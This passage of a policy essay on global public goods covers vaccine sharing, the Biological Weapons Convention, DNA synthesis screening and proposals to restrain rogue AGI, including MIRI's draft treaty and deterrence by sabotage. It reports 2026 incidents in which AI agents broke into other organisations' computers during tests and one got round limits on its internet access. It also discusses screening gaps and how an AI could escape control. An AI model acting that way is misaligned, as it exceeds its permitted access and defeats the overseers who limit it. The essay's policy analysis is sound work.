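The agreement's modest powers are therefore less of a weakness than they seem, because most of these jobs don't require a world health authority that can overrule governments. The agreement is weakest where a government can gain at others' expense by concealing an outbreak or keeping doses at home. Its only conditions on emergency trade restrictions are that they be targeted, proportionate and temporary, and India could have argued in 2021 that its export ban met all three. The absence of the United States matters more for vaccines than it would for surveillance because American companies own so much of the technology, though those companies could still sign their own contracts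 with WHO.

### Who goes without

In May 2020 Xi Jinping told the World Health Assembly that a Chinese COVID-19 vaccine would become a global public good, and other leaders made similar promises. Critics object that this language hid the most important decision, which was who would get the first doses. A public good by definition reaches everyone, so calling a vaccine a public good makes it sound as if inventing the vaccine removes the need to ration it.

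This is a good objection to the slogan but a weaker one to the theory, because economists who are careful with the framework distinguish a vaccine's recipe, which any number of factories can use at once, from its doses, which run out. Making that distinction early would have shown that COVAX needed binding claims on production as well as money for research.

A deeper criticism is that the framework directs money towards diseases that threaten rich countries. When Barrett wrote in 2004, measles killed about 750,000 children a year in developing countries. Rich countries that had eliminated it gained nothing directly by paying to control it elsewhere, so he concluded that such help would essentially be aid. Malaria still kills about 600,000 people a year, mostly African children, but poses little danger to Europe or North America. A government that paid only for global public goods would neglect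 both diseases.

Appeals to self-interest can also persuade governments that care little about foreigners. The smallpox campaign saved millions of lives in poor countries, partly because rich ones wanted to stop vaccinating. Eradication also requires donors to reach the poorest and most isolated people eventually, though they may come last. The review *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?* (2015) found that the most efficient strategies may not give priority to the poorest, and that equity improves only if programmes actively pursue it.

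Reaching these people for one disease doesn't guarantee that anyone will help them with another. In the Nigerian settlement that Adepoju describes, residents were still phoning the vaccination organiser about other health problems more than a year after his project ended. The polio programme had reason to find them because a single unvaccinated group can keep the virus alive. Treating their other illnesses may do nothing for people abroad, so the case for it has to rest on fairness or compassion.

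## Engineered pandemics: restraint, screening and defences

An engineered pandemic begins with an act that someone expected to gain from, either a deliberate release or an experiment that then goes wrong. Protection against it is therefore a mutual-restraint good. Natural outbreaks differ because nobody decides to start them and they harm every government they reach. Once the pathogen is spreading, both kinds of pandemic require much the same surveillance and vaccines.

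A state that released a contagious disease would probably infect its own people, and other states could punish it. Few states have built biological weapons, but the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972 and then secretly ran the largest such programme in history.

Laboratory workers don't want accidents, but they get the benefits of risky research, while most of the harm from an accident would fall on others. The last person to die of smallpox caught it in Birmingham, England, in 1978, a year after the last natural case. She worked in a building that housed a smallpox laboratory.

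Small groups are the hardest to deter, though most have lacked the skill to make biological weapons. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and money, but its attempts in the early 1990s failed. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax to American journalists and senators, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender worked at an army laboratory, so he would have had training that few people have.

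### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* counts 190 members, while CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) counts 189 and eight states outside the convention. Israel has never signed, and Egypt and Syria have signed but not ratified.

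The convention has almost no staff. Five officials and an intern served as the secretariat for its December 2025 meeting, according to UNODA's *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). By comparison, the body that verifies the ban on chemical weapons employs about 500 people.

Inspection would also be harder than for nuclear weapons. Inspectors can measure a country's uranium, but a large stock of bacteria can grow from a tiny sample, and the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating a verification protocol, until the United States refused to support it in 2001 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

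In 2022 they set up a working group to try again. By the end of its August 2026 session, delegates had formally or informally agreed on 93.5 percent of its report's text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). They have five working days left, from 7 to 11 December.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) working group decides by consensus, so a single delegation can block agreement, and the parts already agreed bind nobody if the whole report fails. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two objectors in recent sessions. The United States has also held up text on whether outside donors such as the European Union may pay for assistance to members. At the annual meeting in December 2025, delegations could not agree on the programme of work, and the meeting closed on the first of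 its three days.

Even if the talks fully succeeded, they would not create inspectors. The draft would set up one body to advise on new science and another to promote peaceful cooperation, but on verification it only lists what future talks might discuss. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that failure could make the whole process collapse.

President Trump offered another route in September 2025, "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" (quoted in Fluegel 2025, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*). Software might help members of the Biological Weapons Convention compare the information they already share. But *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* (Georgetown Security Studies Review) points out that it can't create a verification regime they haven't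 agreed to.

CBW Events gives the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) much of the credit for keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. That is plausible, because a ban without inspectors can hold when few states want to break it, but the convention didn't stop the Soviet Union from breaking it. The BWC has the near-universal membership of level 3 on the authority scale but mostly the tools of level 1. The world relies on national laws, which Resolution 1540 requires, to keep small groups from getting these weapons.

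### Screening orders for DNA

Synthetic DNA offers a narrower point of control. Many laboratories order it from specialist companies, and someone who wanted to build a dangerous virus from a published sequence might do the same. A supplier that screens orders compares each one with databases of dangerous sequences. If it finds a match, it looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA (Gammack, *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*).

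The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen orders, has long claimed that they account for about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. But a buyer who wants to avoid screening needs only one supplier outside the consortium, however small. About 34 percent of the world's suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*.

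Tests have exposed large gaps in screening. In 2023 researchers at MIT, with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised fragments of a dangerous virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 filled the order. No law required the suppliers to refuse. A team led by Microsoft scientists reported in *Science* in 2025 that screening software missed many toxins that AI had redesigned. After an update, the software caught about 97 percent of those most likely to work.

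Screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning a customer away, so a supplier that skips it may win the business. Gammack, who works for a supplier, therefore wants the government to make screening compulsory. So far, the main rules bind few suppliers directly.

| Place | Main rule | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| United States | White House policy of 5 November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them |
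| European Union | European Commission's proposal of December 2025 for compulsory screening | Nobody until the European Parliament and member states adopt it |
| United Kingdom | Government guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, since it is voluntary |
| China | Biosecurity Law of 2021 | Biotechnology in general, with no explicit duty to screen DNA orders |

Under the American policy, described in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with software that a federal agency has tested. They must also check who their customers are, report suspicious orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who buys from a supplier that doesn't meet these requirements can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation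 can count against the whole institution.

Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier. A Senate bill from January 2026 would require screening by every supplier that sells to American customers, with audits and simulated attacks, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. Congress has not yet passed it.

### How many suppliers are enough?

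Suppose an attacker tries DNA suppliers at random until one sells to him or the police catch him. Suppliers that screen always refuse him. The table shows his chance of getting the DNA.

| Suppliers that don't screen | No refusal leads to arrest | Half of refusals lead to arrest | Every refusal leads to arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 33% | 20% |
| 5% | 100% | 10% | 5% |
| 1% | 100% | 2% | 1% |

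If suppliers refuse suspicious orders without reporting them, screening by 99 percent of suppliers only makes an attacker try more often. Reporting makes partial coverage much more valuable. It also helps against customers who split an order among several suppliers so that each part looks harmless. But an attacker who already knows which suppliers don't screen can go straight to them, so coverage eventually has to be almost complete.

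Still, there are far fewer suppliers than customers, and a few governments have authority over most of the suppliers. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that making access to the American market conditional on screening could spread the practice further without a treaty. This resembles the pressure that banks put on countries with weak laws against terrorist financing. But a foreign supplier could screen only its American orders, so the condition would have to cover all its sales.

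ChinaTalk proposes adding screening to the agenda for talks between the United States and China, since neither has a strong reason to oppose it. If both countries and the European Union required screening, a level 2 coalition would cover most of the market. Level 3 trade restrictions might then be enough to bring in the remaining countries with suppliers.

Benchtop synthesisers could undo much of this. These machines print DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, so 1,000 laboratories that each own one are in effect 1,000 more suppliers. The new American policy requires covered machines to refuse any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use. Regulators can then concentrate on the manufacturers instead of every owner. The policy doesn't affect unrestricted machines already in use, and a skilled owner might disable the check. The rule is therefore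 worth spreading before many more laboratories buy the machines.

### Laboratory accidents

A laboratory that has passed every customer and order check can still have an accident. Preventing accidents depends on training, equipment and inspections, which are the job of national regulators. WHO publishes a biosafety manual but can't enforce it.

Smallpox is an exception. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, may keep the virus, and WHO teams inspect both. Extending this to other dangerous pathogens would be much harder. A 2023 survey by researchers at King's College London and George Mason University counted 69 laboratories of the highest safety level in 27 countries, including those under construction or planned. Many more work at lower levels.

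Even a competent national regulator may approve too many risky experiments if it considers only the expected harm to its own country. International minimum standards could correct this, but they would need inspections that states have accepted only in special cases.

Scientists can sometimes agree not to pursue dangerous research while few of them are able to do it. In December 2024 a group of 38 argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. UNODA lists an August 2026 briefing on the subject for BWC delegates. Such an agreement, like the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA, depends on everyone with the necessary skill joining.

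### Does AI create more people who could do it?

A pathogen's sequence may be public, but using it takes practical skill that people usually learn from others in a laboratory. If AI can teach that skill, many more people may need restraining.

The most direct test is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial published in February 2026. In summer 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus. One group could use AI models, while the other had only ordinary internet sources. The main outcome was completion of the core tasks, which 5.2 percent of the AI group (about four people) and 6.6 percent of the internet group (about five) achieved. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

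With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though again not significantly. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. If five tasks were independent, making each 1.4 times as likely to succeed would make completing all five more than five times as likely, while a ratio of 0.74 would make it less than a quarter as likely. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence about smaller effects.

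Developers' own assessments are more worrying, though they mostly measure how much models help with planning, and a better plan may not help someone who can't carry it out. Anthropic and OpenAI both tightened their safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that their newest models would help novices make biological weapons. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 helped people with relevant expertise write substantially better plans than earlier models had, but the plans still contained errors that would have made them fail.

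By August 2026 the Simon Institute was describing AI as beginning to lower barriers of practical knowledge and planning. This claim comes from its description of a briefing it organised for BWC delegates, with speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Shanghai AI Laboratory, and is not a research finding. But AI models have improved a great deal since the trial, so its result offers little reassurance about current models. It seems wise to prepare for more capable actors without assuming that there are already many.

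### Defences that work without anyone's restraint

Respirators, clean air and vaccines protect people whether the disease came from an animal, an accident or an attack. Some defences also work before anyone has identified the pathogen.

Suppose each infected person would infect three others. If cleaner indoor air prevents 40 percent of these infections, the number falls to 1.8. If respirators then halve it, it falls to 0.9, and the outbreak shrinks. A disease twice as contagious would still spread, but at 1.8 new infections per case instead of six, which would give hospitals and vaccine makers more time.

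Respirators are probably the cheapest defence for keeping hospitals, food supplies and power stations running. A reusable one lasts for years and costs roughly $30, so equipping 50 million essential workers would cost about $1.5 billion. It is hard to maintain a stockpile that nobody uses for a decade. The United States handed out about 85 million disposable respirators during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced most of them when COVID-19 arrived.

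More ventilation, filters or ultraviolet light can clean the air in buildings. A Harvard-led study in 2015 estimated that doubling the ventilation in offices would cost less than $40 per person per year. For a country of 340 million, that would be at most about $14 billion a year, excluding work on buildings that can't handle the extra air. Fewer colds and better concentration would offset some of this cost. The number of infections these measures prevent in practice is less clear. A trial of ultraviolet lamps in Australian care homes, published in 2025, found no significant reduction in its main measure of infections.

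Pathogen-agnostic detection means sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage, and looking for anything unfamiliar that is becoming more common. It can find a disease that no existing test covers. Greater sensitivity adds only a limited amount of warning time. If infections double every five days, a system that can detect an outbreak at a tenth of the size gives about 17 more days. The extra time helps only if a government is willing to act on an uncertain signal.

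The first COVID-19 vaccine took 326 days from the release of the virus's genome sequence to approval. CEPI wants to cut this to 100 days, and researchers at Imperial College London estimated that meeting that target would have prevented more than eight million deaths in the pandemic. In 2021 the White House proposed a programme of vaccines, tests, protective equipment and other defences costing $65.3 billion over seven to ten years. The International Monetary Fund expected COVID-19 to cost the world $13.8 trillion by 2024, so the programme would pay for itself if it prevented half of one percent of such a loss.

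### How far can defence replace enforcement?

These defences make each country less dependent on the others. A country that stocks enough respirators and cleans its air protects itself, like the islander who builds a dike around his own land, so it has its own reasons to pay and can start without waiting for a treaty. Rich countries could protect themselves at level 0, then help poorer ones through a level 2 coalition. Without that help, countries that can't afford the equipment would still depend entirely on everyone else's restraint.

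But defences rarely prevent the first infections, and an attacker can look for their weaknesses. He might release several diseases at once, or choose one that spreads unnoticed for months or mainly inside homes, where few people would wear respirators. Rules on DNA suppliers and laboratories matter most in these cases because they can prevent the attack or accident.

Good defences could probably remove most of the case for coercing reluctant states if the threat were a single disease no worse than those found in nature. They could not do so today for the worst engineered diseases. Universal enforcement against those diseases would still mainly have to reach DNA suppliers, makers of benchtop machines and high-risk laboratories, which most governments can already regulate at home. Level 4 authority between states would be necessary only if a government sheltered one of these companies or laboratories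 and neither help nor trade pressure persuaded it to stop.

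## Preventing rogue AGI: who must be kept from building it

An AI system that escaped human control could harm every country, whichever one built it. Protection against rogue AGI is better described as a problem of mutual restraint than as a weakest-link good, because a developer may expect to gain from building a system it can't control. Some writers on extreme risks treat it as a weakest-link good, like protection against engineered pandemics, because everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer.

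In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that nobody should build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, with today's methods. Developers train current AI models instead of programming them line by line, so nobody can simply look up a model's goals or rewrite them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a superintelligence built this way would wipe out humanity. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, on the book's website, adds that it wouldn't matter who was in charge.

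Careful developers may achieve little by holding back unless reckless ones do too. This argument depends on three claims: that one uncontrolled system is enough to cause a catastrophe, that nobody could stop it, and that many developers could build it.

### Could one system overpower everyone?

Nobody has built a system capable enough to settle this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at all tasks. Such estimates can justify a lot of caution, but they are still opinions.

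There is better evidence that developers can accidentally lose control of a system. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. In September, OpenAI said it was pausing the training of its most capable models after another agent got round limits on its internet access. People noticed and stopped these incidents, so the incidents don't show that one system could defeat everyone's defences.

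The incidents also happened at two of the leading companies in the field. A mistake may do the most harm where the most capable systems are, although the term "weakest link" suggests a backward or careless developer. Other developers may have had similar incidents without disclosing them, so these disclosures don't show who is least careful.

Whether anyone could stop an uncontrolled AI system depends partly on how far ahead of other systems it is. If one system improved itself very quickly, it might sabotage rival projects before they could oppose it. If several developers reached similar capabilities at about the same time, defenders would have powerful AI as well. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because AI may help attackers find new weapons before anyone has built a defence. If protective AI does work well, fewer developers need restraining.

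### How many developers could build it?

At present, few actors must be kept from building rogue AGI, mainly because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of them. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors these chips use. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that etch those processors. People with the necessary skills are also scarce. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that a few hundred people may be critical to frontier work.

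But other developers are not far behind the leaders. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up.

Open-weight models shorten these delays because their developers publish the trained model, which anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall. If that lag continued, a dangerous capability developed inside one closely guarded company could appear in a downloadable model within months, and nobody could recall the copies.

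There may be fewer independent developers than the lag suggests. A few companies train the leading open-weight models, and governments could forbid them to publish the weights. Those companies also learn from the leaders' products and research, so they would probably slow down if the leaders stopped. But the risk still depends heavily on the number of developers. If five developers each have a 2 percent chance per year of losing control of a catastrophic system, the risk formula for independent actors gives a total yearly risk of about 10 percent. With fifty such developers, the risk rises to 64 percent.

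### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty in November 2025. It would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, until researchers knew how to build it safely. The United States and China would form its Executive Council, each with a veto, and a technical body would run inspections and adjust the treaty's limits.

The limits apply to the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

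| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and developers may use only techniques on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from exceptions such as medical technology or self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

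These limits are low. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece from a security policy centre in Geneva, reports that South Korean rules and a Chinese framework use roughly 10²⁶ FLOP to identify the most powerful systems. MIRI's ban would start at a hundredth of that. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above MIRI's limit. Scher and colleagues would rather set the limit too low than too high because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

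Governments would start with chips because they are easier to count than training runs. Within 120 days, anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to house them in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely for permitted work, such as running existing models.

With 16 unmonitored H100s, a developer could pass the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in about a week, but reaching the ban at 10²⁴ would take about two years, which is impractically long. Slightly larger groups of chips are a harder problem because inspectors have to find them. Scher and colleagues expect data centres with 100,000 chips to be easy to find, and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Inspectors might well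 miss some of the undeclared clusters that the treaty would ban.

Inspectors could install cameras in declared facilities, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to check that operators had described it honestly. If they couldn't verify what a group of chips was doing, its operator would have to switch it off. Countries would also have 24 hours to open a suspected secret site. But these surprise inspections would need the Executive Council's unanimous approval, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on spying and on whistleblowers, to whom members would offer asylum.

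The treaty would also ban research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train. Governments would interview researchers, track their jobs and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but see no other way to stop better methods from gradually undoing the limits on chips.

### States that refuse or leave

Members would deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty. If a country or company still moved towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions. As a last resort they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and other members would promise not to retaliate. The draft calls these measures protective actions and allows them against members, outsiders and former members.

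Under the draft, leaving would be much harder than leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which North Korea quit while keeping its nuclear facilities. A state would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Even then, other countries could attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. The draft is on level 3 of the authority scale for countries that join and stay, and on level 4 for all others.

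Force might also be less effective than it looks. A large data centre is visible and easy to damage, but its owner can copy a trained model to another site before an attack. The attackers might then destroy the building but lose track of the model, much as inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium.

In an online essay, the MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that the plan can work even if many countries stay out. Members could offer newcomers supervised computing power and technical help, and the United States and China could pay most of the early monitoring costs. Countries that stayed out would be banned from selling AI services to members. Their existing chips would wear out, and they could hardly build modern replacements without parts from companies in member countries.

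The team also describes the trouble non-member countries could cause. AI researchers might move there, and members might secretly do forbidden work there. Firms there, with no safety costs, could charge less than firms in member countries, which might then lobby their governments against membership. A state that thought it could build AGI before anyone stopped it might rush to do so.

This supports partial membership more than partial coverage, because the coalition would still apply its main rule to the whole world, by denying outsiders chips and attacking their projects if necessary. The team says that a pause without global coverage can't fully remove the risk, and considers it vital that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join. Dozens of small countries could refuse to sign without much effect, but a refusal by China or the United States would probably defeat the plan.

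### How long would control of chips last?

Enriching enough uranium for a bomb takes about as much work as it did decades ago, but training an AI model of a given ability takes less and less computation. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the requirement falls by a factor of three every year. A single invention can speed up the decline, as the transformer did. This design, which is behind most current language models, cut the requirement by a factor of about 7.2 on its own.

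Suppose building a dangerous system takes 1,000 times as much computation as an outsider can afford. If g is the factor by which the requirement falls each year, the outsider catches up after

t = ln 1,000 / ln g

years. The table applies this to several rates of progress. It also shows when 16 H100s, the most that anyone could keep undeclared, could do in one year what takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. With today's methods that would take them 200 years.

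| Yearly fall in the computation required | Outsider 1,000 times short catches up | 16 H100s match a 10²⁶ FLOP run |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | Never |
| 3 times | 6.3 years | 4.8 years |
| 3 times, plus one invention like the transformer | 4.5 years | 3.0 years |
| 16 times | 2.5 years | 1.9 years |

The rate of 16 is an assumption about very fast progress, not part of the historical estimate. Even at three times a year, controls on chips alone would delay AGI by years rather than decades. Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop the research too, though it is much harder to verify that research has stopped than to verify the location of a data centre.

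How long the outsider takes to catch up also depends on its supply of chips. If it lost a third of its chips every year to wear and couldn't replace them, each year's threefold fall in the requirement would narrow the gap only by a factor of two, and catching up would take ten years. If smugglers doubled its supply every year, catching up would take just under four years. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects that a state with few chips would need many years of research to overcome the coalition's advantage. That is plausible if researchers elsewhere have stopped publishing better methods.

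Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system needs, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than 1,000. Controls that would expire in six years may still be worth having if governments or researchers use the time well.

### A coalition of democracies

Countries that trust one another could act sooner than the United States and China together. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that governments require independent tests of the most powerful models and have the power to block their release. He also wanted democracies to coordinate their rules, share advanced chips with trusted partners and deny them to adversaries. According to *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026), a critique published by the Toda Peace Institute, he treated participation by all countries as a longer-term aim.

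Ryan objects that the dangers extend beyond the coalition's borders. A coalition can't inspect the countries it excludes, and they are unlikely to feel bound by rules they didn't help write. He contrasts such a coalition with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors, which governments designed for rivals as well as allies. He would start a United Nations process on verifying AI, give the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks a central role in setting standards, and let a body with wider membership restrict the most dangerous systems.

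Ryan's point about inspection is stronger than his point about legitimacy. China's developers are the closest to the leading American ones, so a coalition without China leaves out one of the two countries whose restraint matters most. Denying China chips might delay it, but could also convince its government that it is in a race it must not lose. Most of the countries Ryan wants to include couldn't build AGI anyway, so legitimacy matters less for stopping a project in the next few years than for rules that have to last for decades.

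Ryan takes the failed talks on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention as a reason to start a United Nations process early, but their failure also suggests that any large power could stall a new process. Amodei's coalition needs only level 2 between states, while Ryan's certifying body would need level 3 and the consent of the countries it most needs to restrain.

### Deterrence by sabotage

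In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a form of restraint that requires no treaty, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A state that saw a rival about to gain overwhelming power through AI could disrupt the rival's project, first with covert sabotage or cyberattacks and, if those failed, by bombing its data centres. If every major power expects this, none has much to gain from seeking such power.

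Suppose a project costs a country 3 to attempt and would be worth 10 if finished. The country is deterred if its rivals have more than a 70 percent chance of stopping the project, because it would then get back less than 3 on average. If hiding the project or moving it underground cuts that chance to 50 percent, the country expects to get back 5, so it goes ahead.

Countries that threaten sabotage must also believe they can carry it out. The MIRI Technical Governance Team warns that a state unsure whether it can stop a forbidden project may join the race instead. Concentrating chips in a few known facilities makes sabotage easier, which Scher and colleagues mention as an advantage of their plan. Without a treaty, a country that feared an attack would try to scatter or hide its chips.

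Deterrence is least useful against accidents. The break-ins of 2026 happened during tests, which no foreign government would have recognised as a bid for world power. A company could lose control of a far more dangerous system in the same way. If both sides have nuclear weapons, an attack on a data centre might also start the kind of catastrophe it was meant to prevent. When a few powerful states threaten sabotage, each exercises level 4 authority on its own, and nobody judges whether it has identified the right target.

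### The case against global control

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, rejects both global regulation and pauses. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer (2023) argues that many countries would never give up AI capabilities that their adversaries were developing. He also thinks that control could create worse dangers than it prevents, by holding back useful inventions, limiting freedom or making countries more hostile to one another.

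Instead, he wants constant communication between governments, companies and professional bodies, and "soft law", which is informal rules and norms that courts don't enforce. He also wants the United States to match its adversaries' capabilities. The communication belongs on level 1 of the authority scale. It could help well-meaning developers learn from one another's accidents, but it wouldn't stop a developer who understood the risk and accepted it.

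Thierer's warning about freedom applies to MIRI's treaty, under which governments would track researchers, centralise computing power and decide which methods people could study. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse these powers. They reply that the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology ever made. They propose narrow powers, openness and shared international control as safeguards.

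That reply is persuasive only to people who expect superintelligence fairly soon. If it is far off or impossible, the treaty would impose its burdens for little benefit. Even if it is near, the surveillance would still do some harm, particularly if the halt lasts for decades and governments get used to their new powers.

A single international project would need less surveillance of its own researchers, since they would all work in one place. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it would still require a ban everywhere else, because otherwise competition from outsiders would leave it no time to be careful. They also doubt that its managers could keep refusing promising experiments for decades, and cite the Challenger disaster, which happened after NASA had already delayed the launch three times.

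### Would the leading country join?

Whether Thierer is right that countries won't agree depends partly on their incentives. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines these with a simple model of two rival powers. The report concerns a proposed device that would sit beside an AI chip and could prove what the chip had been used for, or block work that broke agreed rules.

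The model sets the value of a working agreement at 1. Let W be the value of winning an AI race, q the chance of winning it and p the chance that it ends in a catastrophe for both sides. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as 0. A country prefers the agreement if

W × (1 − p) × q < 1

Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 as a reasonable value for W. W is close to 1 for a state that would be content with its present position, and could be anywhere from 2 to 10 for one that values every extra territory or resource equally. They consider a 10 percent chance of catastrophe a reasonable minimum. With these values, a country should stay in the agreement as long as its chance of winning by breaking it first is less than 74 percent. Inspectors who catch cheating quickly help keep that chance low.

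The same condition applies to joining, but one country may already be well ahead. The table shows how likely that country must think a catastrophe is before it prefers to join.

| Value of winning | Leader has a 50% chance of winning | 80% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Joins even if there is no risk | More than 17% | More than 30% |
| 2 | More than 0% | More than 38% | More than 47% |
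| 3 | More than 33% | More than 58% | More than 65% |

Aarne and Petrie say that a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning may still find it worthwhile to join the agreement. This is true if the leader thinks the risk is above 17 percent. But at their own minimum of 10 percent, racing is worth 1.08 to the leader, slightly more than the agreement.

The other country could make up the difference with a concession worth a little over 0.08, such as giving the leader a larger share of the permitted chips. It expects only 0.27 from a race and gains 0.73 from the agreement, so it would still be much better off. The bargaining problem is therefore smaller than Thierer suggests, if both governments take the risk seriously and agree on who is ahead. A concession may not be enough if the leader wants total dominance or thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely.

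The model probably makes cooperation look too easy, because most governments would rather lose a race than see everyone die. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the leader in the example joins only if it estimates the risk at more than 21 percent. The model also leaves out companies and third countries, any of which might keep racing after the two powers stop.

The device could be used in two ways, each with a weakness. If it only reports violations, both countries keep large numbers of unrestricted chips, so a breakdown of the agreement could set off a very fast race. If it blocks forbidden work, a country that secretly discovers how to disable it gains a large lead while its rival's chips remain restricted. In either case, governments would still have to track chips that don't have the device.

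### What governments and companies agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to begin a dialogue on AI and create a channel for reporting serious incidents (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

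On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. He also said they should have no illusions about their differences. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump was reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The treaty-entry model predicts this reluctance from a leader that thinks its chances are good and isn't very worried about a catastrophe.

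VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) pointed out that Bessent didn't say whether the incident channel was working yet. The two presidents planned to advance the dialogue at their meeting in Shenzhen later that month. A working channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, and might give others time to protect themselves, but it wouldn't limit what anyone could build. Scher and colleagues include such a secure channel among the early steps towards their treaty, so it is useful preparation even for people who want much more than a channel.

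On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to adopt internal controls, hire outside auditors and make a board committee responsible for oversight. The accord is voluntary and courts can't enforce it. In October Trump appointed Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force".

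The accord includes several of the companies most likely to build a dangerous system first, which is an advantage over a treaty made up mostly of countries with no AI industry. But an auditor can only warn a company, and the company is free to ignore the warning. Competition makes companies more likely to do so, because one that stops may lose its place to another.

National rules go somewhat further in places. GCSP finds that governments with very different politics increasingly want developers to test powerful models before release and report serious incidents afterwards. It suggests a common reporting deadline of about 72 hours. In the United States, however, a June 2026 executive order rejected compulsory licensing and set up only a voluntary scheme, in which developers can give the government up to 30 days of access before release.

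### How much authority would be enough?

The proposals range over most of the authority scale.

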